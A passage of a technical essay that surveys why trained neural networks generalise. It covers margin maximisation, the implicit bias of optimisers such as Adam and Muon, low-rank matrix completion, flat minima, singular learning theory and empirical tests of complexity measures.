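*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proves that the direction of the weights converges in homogeneous networks built from standard layers, which Lyu and Li's proof had left open. It does so by showing that the direction travels only a finite distance. The normalised margin of every training example therefore settles to a fixed value. The proof excludes biases and skip connections, but the margins also appeared to settle in a DenseNet, an image network that has both.

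The limit satisfies the first-order conditions, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, for minimising the norm of the weights while giving every example a margin of at least 1. They require the weights to be a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the margin gradients of the examples with the smallest margins. Meeting these conditions guarantees the largest margin for a linear classifier but not for a network, just as a point where a function's slope is zero may not be a minimum.

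Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, show that the limit need not even be locally optimal. A similar small example has two hidden ReLU units and two inputs in the positive class, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼). If one unit is active on both inputs and the other on neither, the inactive unit receives no gradient and never changes, while the active unit eventually points along (0, 1).

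Multiplying each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight gives a vector that can be used to compare norms at a margin of 1. The first unit's vector must then be (0, 4), which gives a squared norm of 8 when its weights are balanced. Two units that each handled one input would have a total squared norm of only 3.9. Even a small change in that direction lowers the norm. Changing the first unit's vector to (−0.1, 3.6) and the second's to (0.2, 0) reduces the squared norm to 7.6 while keeping both margins at 1. Gradient flow cannot make this change because the second unit is inactive.

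Vardi and colleagues prove that such failures occur with positive probability from random starting weights. In a wide network, some unit will probably be active on only one of the inputs, so this particular failure is less of a concern. They also prove that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global optimum. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, they prove that the limit is at least a local optimum if every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every example. Convolutional networks share weights, so this guarantee does not cover them.

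The first-order conditions also make the scaling of the weights much less arbitrary. According to *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021), any solution that meets these conditions in a two-layer leaky ReLU network has incoming and outgoing weights of equal norm at every hidden unit. This is consistent with the conservation law for gradient flow, which keeps the difference between the two squared norms constant, because that difference becomes negligible relative to the norms as both grow without limit.

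### How the optimiser changes the norm

Gradient descent leads to a small parameter norm because each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean distance. Other optimisers use other measures of distance. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, while sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction.

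For a single input (2, 1) in the positive class, the following weights give a margin of 1.

| Method | Weights | Sum of absolute weights | Euclidean norm | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.60 | **0.45** | 0.40 |
| Sign descent | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.47 | **0.33** |

Each method's solution has the lowest value of that method's own norm, so efficiency depends on which norm one uses. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) generalises this to homogeneous networks, proving that under steepest descent in any norm, any limiting direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin relative to that norm.

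*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this to two widely used optimisers. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by its recent typical size, so in the limit it behaves like sign descent and favours solutions whose largest weight is small. Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, sets every non-zero singular value of each update to 1 and favours solutions in which the largest spectral norm of any layer is small. The main results assume smooth activations such as squared ReLU, a decreasing learning rate, and weights whose direction converges.

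Gronich and Vardi leave out the small constant in Adam's denominator, which they argue is usually negligible in practice. With the constant, Adam eventually acts like gradient descent, and they cite a 2021 result by Wang and colleagues showing that the relevant norm is then the Euclidean one.

*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves a similar result for Muon on linear classification. The usual implementation divides the gradient by its norm plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to bring the singular values near 1. Each application multiplies very small singular values by 3.4445, so all five multiply them by about 485. Once the gradient is far below 10⁻⁷/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the update is therefore a constant multiple of the gradient, and Muon converges to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. With inputs of ordinary size,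 the gradient only becomes this small when the training loss is of a similar magnitude, so the theorem may be of little relevance to normal training.

Removing the constant does not necessarily restore the ideal behaviour. In Wu and colleagues' example of a single input matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1, gradient descent gives weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and exact Muon gives equal weights. A simpler, cubic polynomial gives a ratio of 1.57 when applied once and 1.22 when applied twice. Training with a fixed number of applications therefore maximises neither margin.

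Batch size can also affect which solution an optimiser selects. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam maximises the Euclidean margin when it processes one example at a time, whereas full-batch Adam favours solutions whose largest weight is small. Sign descent with momentum favours such solutions at any batch size.

These results complicate the parameter-norm explanation of grokking, because Varma and colleagues trained with AdamW. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 analysis by Xie and Li, in which any point AdamW converges to satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a bound on the largest weight, not on the sum of squares. That analysis may not describe the end of the grokking runs, where gradients are so small that AdamW acts like a penalty on squared weights. The relevant measure of efficiency may therefore change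 during a run.

### Low rank without a small norm

Every margin result above uses some norm to describe the solution that training selects. Matrix completion shows that a norm cannot always do this. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. The network is a product of weight matrices with no activation functions, trained with squared error on the known entries.

Gradient descent from very small weights often finds a matrix of low rank, meaning that a few singular values account for nearly all of it. In a two-layer network trained on the whole target matrix, a singular value σ with target s grows at the rate 2σ(s − σ), so components with larger targets grow sooner. If two components start at 0.001 and have targets of 4 and 1, then at time 2 the larger has reached 3.998 and the smaller only 0.05. The learned matrix is then nearly rank one, although training eventually learns both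 components.

When entries are missing, training may fit the known ones without the smaller components. Soudry and colleagues describe a conjecture by Gunasekar and co-workers that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) when the initial weights and the steps are infinitesimally small. Penalising this sum also favours low rank, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart in most examples.

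Razin and Cohen (2020) separated low norm from low rank with a two-by-two matrix. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry x is unknown. The matrix has rank 2 for every value of x, but when x is large, one singular value dominates. Effective rank measures this dominance. It is calculated by dividing the singular values by their sum and taking the exponential of the entropy of the resulting fractions.

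| x | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 1.001 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, while the effective rank approaches its minimum of 1 only as x goes to infinity. Gradient flow takes x to infinity if the determinant of the product is positive at the start, which is true for half of random starts with symmetric distributions. With balanced layers, no singular value can reach zero in finite time, so the determinant stays positive. This means xd must exceed bc, where b, c and d are the current top-right, bottom-left and bottom-right entries. As training succeeds, b and c approach 1 and d approaches 0, which forces x to grow. Once all three known entries are within 0.01 of their targets, x is at least 98 in absolute value.

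Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, so training cannot be minimising any norm. Effective rank still describes the outcome, but the example depends on the sign of the determinant and uses squared error. For exponential loss, Soudry and colleagues cite a follow-up to Gunasekar's work in which, under additional assumptions, the same kind of factorisation leads to the maximum margin relative to the nuclear norm, whatever the starting weights. Low rank and small norm may therefore both be partial descriptions whose accuracy depends on the loss.

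### Large steps and flat solutions

The margin theorems mostly assume a small learning rate. A larger one also favours flatter minima, because gradient descent cannot stay at a minimum that is too sharp. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum and move further away each time.

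In the network with one hidden unit and the loss ½(aw − 4)², the curvature at a solution, in the direction that changes the output, is w² + a², which is about 64 at w = 8, a = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200, and training that starts close to this solution stays there. With a learning rate of 0.04, the limit is 50. Training from w = 8, a = 0.51 then overshoots the target output by growing amounts for about ten steps before settling near w = 5.35, a = 0.75, where the curvature is 29. Both solutions compute the same function, so in this case the larger step selects flatter weights without affecting generalisation.

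Cohen and co-workers reported in 2021 that ordinary networks often train close to this limit. Under full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature tended to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, while the loss continued to fall unevenly. They called this regime the edge of stability.

Random batches impose a further limit, because the curvature can differ between examples. Suppose η = 0.1 and two examples have curvatures of 0 and 30 in the same direction. Their average is 15, below the full-batch limit of 20, so training on both at once converges. If training uses one example at a time, a step on the first leaves the distance from the minimum unchanged and a step on the second multiplies it by −2, so the distance grows. Random batches therefore favour solutions where the examples have similar curvature.

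It is less clear whether flatness causes generalisation. Keskar and colleagues found that small batches led to flatter minima and that flatness correlated with a smaller generalisation gap. But batch size and learning rate also change other properties, and Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling the weights can make a minimum sharp or flat without changing the function.

The slope of the logits with respect to the input may link flat weights to a simple function. In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) define geometric complexity as the squared size of this slope, averaged over the training examples. They argue that flat solutions tend to have low geometric complexity. One reason may be that the first layer multiplies its weights by the input. If small changes to those weights barely affect the output, small changes to the input can have only a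 limited effect too, provided the weights are not large.

In experiments with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, stronger penalties on the parameter norm, the spectral norms or the steepness of the loss all lowered geometric complexity. Large learning rates and small batches reportedly also keep it low. Geometric complexity depends only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the weights in a way that preserves the function does not affect it. Doubling all the logits, however, quadruples it, so part of the reduction under strong penalties may reflect lower confidence.

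Confidence also weakens the stability limit. In the two-class example from the section on rescaling, with balanced weights and cross-entropy loss, the Hessian trace falls from 0.42 at 88% confidence to 0.091 at 99%, so the largest stable learning rate rises from about 5 to 22. Large steps can therefore exclude sharp solutions in the middle of training, but they become less restrictive as the network grows confident.

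### The volume of weights that fit the data

Flat regions take up more volume in weight space than sharp ones, which suggests an explanation that does not depend on gradient descent. Training may usually find functions that generalise because most weight settings that fit the data compute such functions.

A simple argument shows when most weight settings that fit the training data would generalise well. Suppose a fraction p of all weight settings, drawn from some fixed distribution, computes the true function. A setting with a true error above 5% fits n random examples with probability at most 0.95^n, so settings that fit the data but generalise this badly make up at most 0.95^n of all settings on average. If p is 10⁻²⁰, this bound equals p at about 900 examples. With 2,000 examples, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so nearly every setting that fits the data generalises well. The calculation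 does not use the number of weights.

The argument depends on the distribution the weights are drawn from. Without one, volume is not a useful measure, because the region around almost every minimum of a ReLU network has infinite volume. For real networks and datasets, p is also unknown, and learning a true function that the network can represent only with very unusual weights would take far more data.

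In 2021, Mingard and co-workers tested how well volume predicts the outcome of training. They defined a function by the labels a network gives to a set of test images, and estimated how often stochastic gradient descent finds each function that fits the training data. They compared this with the function's Bayesian probability, which is its share of the random weight settings that fit the same data. The two agreed well over many orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions had low error. The choice of optimiser and training settings had a smaller effect. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities using an approximation based on infinitely wide networks, which may account for some of the agreement or disagreement.

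In 2023, Chiang and co-workers tested a "guess and check" method that uses no gradients. It draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. On small training sets, these networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. This is strong evidence that gradient descent is not necessary for generalisation in these cases. But the method works only with few examples. If the probability p of drawing the true function is 10⁻²⁰, finding it would take about 10²⁰ guesses.

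Peleg and Hein replied in 2024 with experiments that varied the size of the network, again with little training data. Wider networks generalised better when trained by stochastic gradient descent, but not when randomly sampled to fit the same data. Greater depth harmed generalisation about equally in both cases. In these experiments, volume explained the effect of depth but not the benefit of width, which had to come from the training algorithm.

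### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the role of volume precise for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives each weight setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average training loss. The total probability of a region of weights therefore depends on both its loss and its volume. Minus the logarithm of this total, up to a constant shared by all regions, is approximately

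nL + λ log n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. Lower totals mean higher probability.

A region has a learning coefficient of λ if the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the region's minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε falls. For a single weight w with loss w², the values of w that qualify lie within √ε of zero, so λ is ½. For loss w⁴, they lie within the fourth root of ε of zero, so λ is ¼. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume by a factor of 10 in the first case but only about 3.2 in the second.

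The term λ log n follows from this definition. With n examples, weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum remain plausible. Their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of (1/n)^λ is λ log n. In an ordinary statistical model with d weights, λ is d/2. Neural networks are singular, meaning that many weight changes leave the function the same, so λ can be much smaller than d/2.

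Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.08 and a λ of 50.

| Examples n | Total for the simple solution | Total for the complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 425 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,261 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 8,576 | Complex |

The two solutions swap order at about 22,600 examples. Near this point, a little more data can move almost all the probability from one solution to the other, because a difference of 10 in the totals means odds of 22,000 to 1.

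Raising confidence in the correct label from 99% to 99.9% on every example lowers the total loss nL by about 9 when n is 1,000. A Bayesian learner would therefore favour the more confident region unless its volume was smaller by a factor of more than about 8,500. With 100,000 examples, the loss falls by about 905, so the learner would favour the more confident region even if its volume was smaller by a far larger factor. A Gaussian prior adds a penalty for large weights that does not grow with n, so the parameter norm matters less relative to λ log n as n increases.

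The theory also gives the expected loss on new data, which for large n exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n. With a λ of 50 and 10,000 examples, the excess is 0.005. This formula approximates the actual error, whereas the norm-based results give upper bounds. The approximation assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region, but cross-entropy on perfectly fitted data approaches its minimum only as the weights grow without limit.

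The one-unit example shows why rescaling leaves λ unchanged. The strip of low-loss weights is 2.8 times narrower around w = 8, a = 0.5 than around w = a = 2, but its width shrinks in proportion to √ε at both points, so λ is ½ at both. Practical estimates of λ are less robust to rescaling because they usually rely on random samples of the weights near a solution, with noise of a fixed size, and rescaling can change which weights this noise reaches.

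Results about Bayesian learning may not apply to gradient descent. The Bayesian calculation compares all regions at once, while gradient descent follows one path and can stay in the region it reaches. In the table above, a network that had settled on the simple solution might stay there at 100,000 examples if every short path to the complex one went through higher loss. The Bayesian probabilities also don't depend on the optimiser or learning rate, although gradient descent, Adam and Muon can end at different solutions on the same data. Filan notes that the clearest transitions in singular learning theory happen as data is added, while those in grokking happen as training continues on the same data.

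### Solutions that training does not reach

All four accounts describe which solutions training favours, but training may not reach the best of them. In the grokking experiments, networks that differed only in their random seed learned circuits of different efficiency. Filan had expected gradient descent to find the most efficient circuit of each kind. Varma replied that this is not clear for either gradient descent or Adam, since practitioners often train a network from many seeds, perhaps 100, and keep the few that perform best. He also pointed to the semi-grokking runs, where test accuracy jumped as networks switched from less efficient generalising circuits to more efficient ones. These switches would not happen if training always found the optimal circuit.

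Gradient descent can fail to reach a solution even when the training objective favours it. Suppose a network is trained with squared loss on an input of 1 and a target of 4, and dropout switches off each hidden unit with probability one half. With one unit, the lowest average loss is 8, reached when the unit contributes 2 on average. With two units contributing 1.33 each on average, the loss falls to 5.33, so the objective favours using both. But if the second unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, it never starts to contribute, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight and is therefore zero. If the weights were very small instead, the unit would start to contribute, but slowly.

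How strongly training selects for a complexity measure depends on how easily training can lower it. Weight decay lowers the parameter norm directly, whatever the data. Dropout robustness may be harder to improve, as Filan suggested, because training estimates it from random masks and may have to build up several units together. The normalised margin is even harder to improve without a penalty, because the gradient that improves it shrinks as the loss falls. Differences in starting weights or training time could therefore leave two networks with very different values of a hard-to-improve measure, even if lower values are associated with better generalisation.

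## Tests of the measures across trained networks and language models

To test whether a complexity measure predicts generalisation, researchers train many networks with different settings, rank them by the measure, and compare this ranking with the ranking by generalisation gap.

### How a confounding setting creates a correlation

Suppose four networks differ in depth and in batch size, the number of examples behind each update.

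| Network | Layers | Batch size | Measure | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 32 | 10 | 20% |
| B | 4 | 128 | 9 | 22% |
| C | 8 | 32 | 4 | 12% |
| D | 8 | 128 | 3 | 14% |

Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs of networks that the measure orders correctly, minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here, the measure correctly orders the four pairs that combine a shallow network with a deep one, but wrongly orders the other two pairs (A and B, C and D). The correlation is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

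The measure agrees with the generalisation gap only because deeper networks have both a lower measure and a smaller gap. When two networks have equal depth, the measure ranks them in the wrong order every time.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also use a controlled version, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting. It computes a correlation for each setting and averages the results. In the example, the correlation is 1 when only depth varies and −1 when only batch size varies, so the average is 0. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a measure that identified depth perfectly but ranked networks of equal depth at random would have an ordinary correlation of 0.36 and a controlled one of 0.11.

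The controlled version still cannot prove causation. For example, raising the learning rate might lower both the measure and the gap without the measure affecting the gap.

### More than 40 measures on 10,000 networks

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings of a convolutional network: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Each setting had three values, and they trained networks with all 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. With five repetitions and a further run on photographs of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They used these networks to test over 40 measures.

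The next table gives some of the correlations with the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10. The last column compares networks that differ only in their dropout rate.

| Measure | Ordinary | Controlled | Only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
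| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.52 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.83 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.76 |

For comparison, adding a random error of about 2 percentage points to the true gap gave scores of 0.71 and 0.49. The best measure therefore did about as well as this noisy version of the gap in the controlled comparison, and clearly worse in the ordinary one.

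That measure depends on how much the weights can change, relative to their own size, before the training error exceeds 10%. Unlike most other forms of sharpness, it is not affected by scaling up the logits, because it counts errors instead of measuring the loss.

The spectral-norm bound correlated negatively with the generalisation gap for all seven settings. The correlation was −0.91 when only depth varied, because deeper networks had smaller gaps but much larger bounds. This is consistent with such bounds growing exponentially with depth, which makes them vacuous.

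Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical confidence of 99%, to keep the training loss from predicting the generalisation gap. They preferred the loss to the training error as a stopping rule because the error is noisier and cannot distinguish between networks once it reaches zero.

Networks with the same loss can differ in their confidence on individual examples. Two networks would both have a loss of about 0.01 if one gave every correct answer a probability of 99%, while the other gave 1% of the correct answers a probability of 37% and the rest almost 100%. The stopping rule was also approximate, since Jiang and colleagues estimated the loss from 100 random batches. The small remaining differences in loss had a correlation of 0.15 with the generalisation gap, higher than that of the parameter norm.

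At a fixed loss, the parameter norm roughly measures efficiency, because it shows how large the weights had to be to reach a given level of confidence. Its controlled correlation of only 0.05 therefore counts against the idea that a more efficient network generalises better, at least across different designs and training methods. Dropout accounts for much of this low correlation, which would be 0.15 without the dropout comparison.

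Networks with more dropout tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, even though their norms were larger and their margins smaller. They were less efficient when measured by norm. This agrees with the earlier finding that dropout and weight decay favour different solutions. A network that generalises well because of dropout can still look complex when judged by its parameter norm.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much each measure reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of their settings are already known. For the least favourable choice of settings, the best measure removed 5.4% of the remaining uncertainty, and the parameter norm removed 0.4%. The spectral-norm bound removed 3.6%, because the test counts any consistent relationship with the gap, including a reversed one.

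### Stricter tests of sharpness

A measure's average correlation can hide settings where it fails, so a stricter test uses the worst setting. In the results of Jiang and colleagues, relative sharpness passes this test, with its lowest correlation, 0.15, for dropout. The path norm barely passes, with 0.05 for the learning rate, and the PAC-Bayes bound fails for dropout and width. Shuofeng Zhang (2025), in *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*, concludes from this study and a 2020 study by Dziugaite and co-workers that no single measure explains generalisation under every change to training.

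The 2023 study by Andriushchenko and co-workers, which found little correlation between adaptive sharpness and generalisation, compared networks of the same architecture, so depth did not vary. In the 2019 study, relative sharpness had its highest correlation with generalisation, 0.82, when depth varied. But the correlation was still 0.76 when only the learning rate varied, so holding depth fixed cannot fully explain the weaker results in the 2023 study.

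Zhang, Sun and Liu also compared networks of the same architecture when they tested Rényi sharpness. They reported the order q that correlated best, but they also searched 13 perturbation sizes for the rival sharpness measures. They proposed a rule for choosing q from the shape of the Hessian's spectrum, which matched the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A fairer test would use this rule to fix q before testing new networks.

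### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

Jiang and colleagues found that removing the parameter norm from their sharpness-based bounds hardly changed the correlations, which suggested that complexity adds little information beyond sharpness. Cheng and colleagues suspected that this result was due to the fixed formula for combining the two, so they kept complexity and sharpness separate.

If one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another, it should have the smaller generalisation gap. If it is less sharp but more complex, there is no prediction, so the pair does not count. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of predictions that are wrong. Two measures unrelated to the gap would have a rate of about 50%.

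Cheng and colleagues tested 16 combinations of four sharpness measures and four complexity measures. The sharpness measures were the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, each computed for tiny perturbations, as is usual, and for large ones. In the main results, the typical large perturbation was half the size of each weight. The complexity measures were the parameter norm, the path norm, the product of spectral norms and a new function norm.

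The function norm is the square root of the sum of a network's squared logits on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average logit. Networks that compute the same function always have the same function norm but can have different path norms.

For each combination of architecture, dataset and optimiser, Cheng and colleagues trained at least 48 networks, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left at least 24 per combination. The table shows contradiction rates for the Hessian trace, and its last three rows pool networks from several settings. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent.

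| Networks | Parameter norm, tiny | Parameter norm, large | Function norm, tiny | Function norm, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, SGD | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation, SGD | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| ResNet18, AdamW | 28.9% | 10.1% | 44.1% | 3.6% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
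| WideResNet without batch normalisation, SGD | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Four architectures, two optimisers | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Six architectures, two datasets | 41.0% | 30.7% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

Perturbation size usually mattered much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. Differences in confidence may be one reason. For example, a classifier with a single weight and an input of 1 has a margin equal to its weight. The next table gives its average rise in loss under random perturbations, divided by the square of their relative size.

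| Margin | Confidence | Sharpness, tiny perturbations | Sharpness, 50% perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 0.004 | 0.24 |

With tiny perturbations, the confident classifier looks about 50 times flatter than the least confident one, because its cross-entropy is nearly constant close to the solution. With large perturbations, the measured sharpness hardly changes with confidence, because the perturbations sometimes reverse the answer and a confident wrong answer has a high loss. Cheng and colleagues set only a maximum training loss, so the networks they compared could still differ greatly in confidence.

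Confidence may also explain part of the function norm's success. Doubling every logit doubles the function norm. In the earlier example of cats and misread dogs, it also doubled the gap in loss without changing the gap in error. Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in loss, so the function norm could perfectly rank networks that differ only in the scale of their logits, even though they all give the same answers. Repeating the analysis with the gap in error would show how much of the result depends on confidence.

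The parameter norm worked well for several networks trained by SGD. In a linear regression across WideResNets with batch normalisation, it explained 95% of the variation in the gap when paired with the large-perturbation eigenvalue, compared with 92% for the function norm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SGD with weight decay keeps the layers balanced, which makes the norm less arbitrary.

Another possible reason applies to networks with batch normalisation, where the norm of the weights before a normalisation step tends to settle at a level that depends on the learning rate and weight decay. Cheng and colleagues varied both settings but did not restrict their comparisons to networks that differ in only one. The norm may therefore partly reflect the training settings, as the measure in the four-network example reflected depth. When they pooled architectures, the parameter norm's contradiction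 rate rose to about 30% even with large perturbations.

Contradiction rates also look better than the error rates of single measures partly because they exclude pairs on which the two measures disagree. Among VGG13 networks with batch normalisation, large-perturbation sharpness alone ordered 21.2% of pairs wrongly, and the function norm 24.1%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 5.1% of pairs and both right in 59.8%, giving a contradiction rate of 7.9%. The actual rate was 2.8%, so the two measures complement each other better than they would if their mistakes were independent.

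The same calculation gives 26% for the WideResNet without batch normalisation, where the actual rate was 31%. No pair of measures had an error rate below 27.7% on these networks, and the function norm alone was wrong for 29.1% of pairs. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether such cases need better measures or a third factor.

Measures that order networks correctly may still not be related to the gap by a simple formula. In the pool with two optimisers, large-perturbation sharpness and the function norm had a contradiction rate of only 6.6%, but a linear combination of them explained 32% of the variation in the gap.

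### Measures that change while test error does not

Shuofeng Zhang tests complexity measures by making routine changes to training that barely affect test error. If a measure then changes greatly, it probably reflects something other than generalisation.

One test measured the path norm of a 50-layer residual network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Test error fell steadily with more training data in every case, but the path norm did not follow the same pattern.

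| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm as training data increases |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Starts near 0.1, falls, then rises beyond about 20,000 examples |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted its training data. With Adam, it rose from about 1 to more than 100 and kept rising after training accuracy reached 100%. With SGD, it stayed near 300 and then slowly declined. Test error was roughly similar in both runs. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the difference, so growing confidence alone cannot explain it.

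Random labels gave a similar result. At a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell sharply and then levelled off as the share of random labels increased, so harder data made the network look simpler. At 0.01, the path norm rose gently. A PAC-Bayes bound had a different problem. Its values were nearly the same for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although test errors on the three datasets differed clearly.

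These comparisons use networks with similar test errors, but even networks with the same error can compute different functions. Zhang also gives a cleaner test for networks whose function stays the same when all the trained weights are multiplied by a constant, as normalisation can ensure. He proves that training with a suitable exponentially rising learning rate and adjusted weight decay produces exactly the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with larger weights. If the weights grow by an extra 0.05% per step, they are about 150 times as large after 10,000 steps.

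In experiments on MNIST, such schedules increased PAC-Bayes measures and path norms by many orders of magnitude while test error barely changed. These weights came directly from a training run, unlike those that Dinh and colleagues rescaled after training.

As an alternative, Zhang recommends a PAC-Bayes bound that uses the probability P that a random network fits the training labels. With n examples, the error ε of a function drawn at random from those that fit satisfies

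−log(1 − ε) < (log(1/P) + log n + log(1/δ) + log(1/γ))/(n − 1),

where δ and γ are the accepted probabilities of an unrepresentative training set and an unlucky draw. If n is 10,000, P is 10⁻⁴³⁴ and both δ and γ are 0.01, the error is below 9.7%. This is a refined version of the earlier argument about the volume of weights that fit the data. In practice, P comes from an approximation based on infinitely wide networks.

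The bound rises smoothly as labels become more random and puts the three datasets in the right order. It does not depend on the trained weights, so the optimiser cannot affect it, and it cannot explain why one optimiser or learning rate leads to better generalisation than another, which is what Jiang and Cheng's studies mostly test.

Zhang acknowledges the objection that a measure should react to the optimiser, because the optimiser helps determine which function the network learns. He replies that the measure should change when predictions change, and only then. The function norm meets this requirement when weights are rescaled, but not when logits keep growing after training accuracy reaches 100%, because it then rises even if no predicted class changes. A measure for predicting error would need to remove this growth, while one for predicting the gap in loss would need to keep it.

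### Language models that see each text once

The correlation results from Jiang, Cheng and Shuofeng Zhang come from image classifiers trained on the same pictures many times. Large language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and often train on each text only once. If a text is new to the model, the loss on that text before the update measures the loss on new data. As long as the data contains few duplicates, there is then almost no generalisation gap for a complexity measure to predict.

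Confidence also has a natural limit in this setting. Suppose a certain phrase is followed by one word 70% of the time and by another 30% of the time. Let d be the difference between their logits, and ignore all other words. The average loss is

log(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.3d.

The loss is lowest at d = 0.85, where it is 0.61 and the model gives the common word a probability of 70%. Raising the probability to 99% would increase the loss to 1.39. A model trained on fresh text therefore cannot keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its logits, because the next occurrence of the phrase may continue differently.

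Weight decay still favours efficient solutions. With d = kP², as in the earlier example with κ = 2, the probability of the common word at the lowest penalised loss is

p = 0.7 − α/(2k).

This is the earlier formula with 0.7 in place of 1. With α = 0.02, the probability is 69% for an efficiency of 1 and 66% for an efficiency of 0.25. Here the penalty moves the model away from the correct probability and slightly raises its loss on new text, so it cannot help by preventing overconfidence. Any benefit must have another source, such as the effect of weight decay on the learning rate of normalised weights, or a preference for solutions that also work on other phrases.

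Repeating the data restores the original trade-off. If the phrase appears only once in the training text and the model trains on that text many times, it can memorise the continuation and raise its confidence towards 100%. With α = 0.02 and an efficiency of 1, the penalty limits that confidence to 99%. If the next occurrence follows the 70% and 30% pattern, the average loss on it is 1.39 when the memorised word is the common one, and higher when it is the rare one.

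α would have to be 0.6, or 30 times as large, to reduce the memorised confidence to 70%. Even with a penalty that strong, the model can still be 99% confident in a general pattern of language if that pattern has an efficiency of 30 because the same weights serve many phrases. The best weight decay for repeated text may therefore be much stronger than for text seen once, if general patterns are more efficient than memorised passages.

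Dropout should also help more when data is repeated, because memorised answers that depend on a few units become less reliable when units are randomly dropped. It clearly helped the transformer that Wei, Kakade and Ma trained on WikiText-103, a dataset small enough that models normally train on it for more than one pass. In a single pass there is little memorisation to prevent, but the noise from dropout still makes predictions less accurate during training, so dropout could easily do more harm than good.
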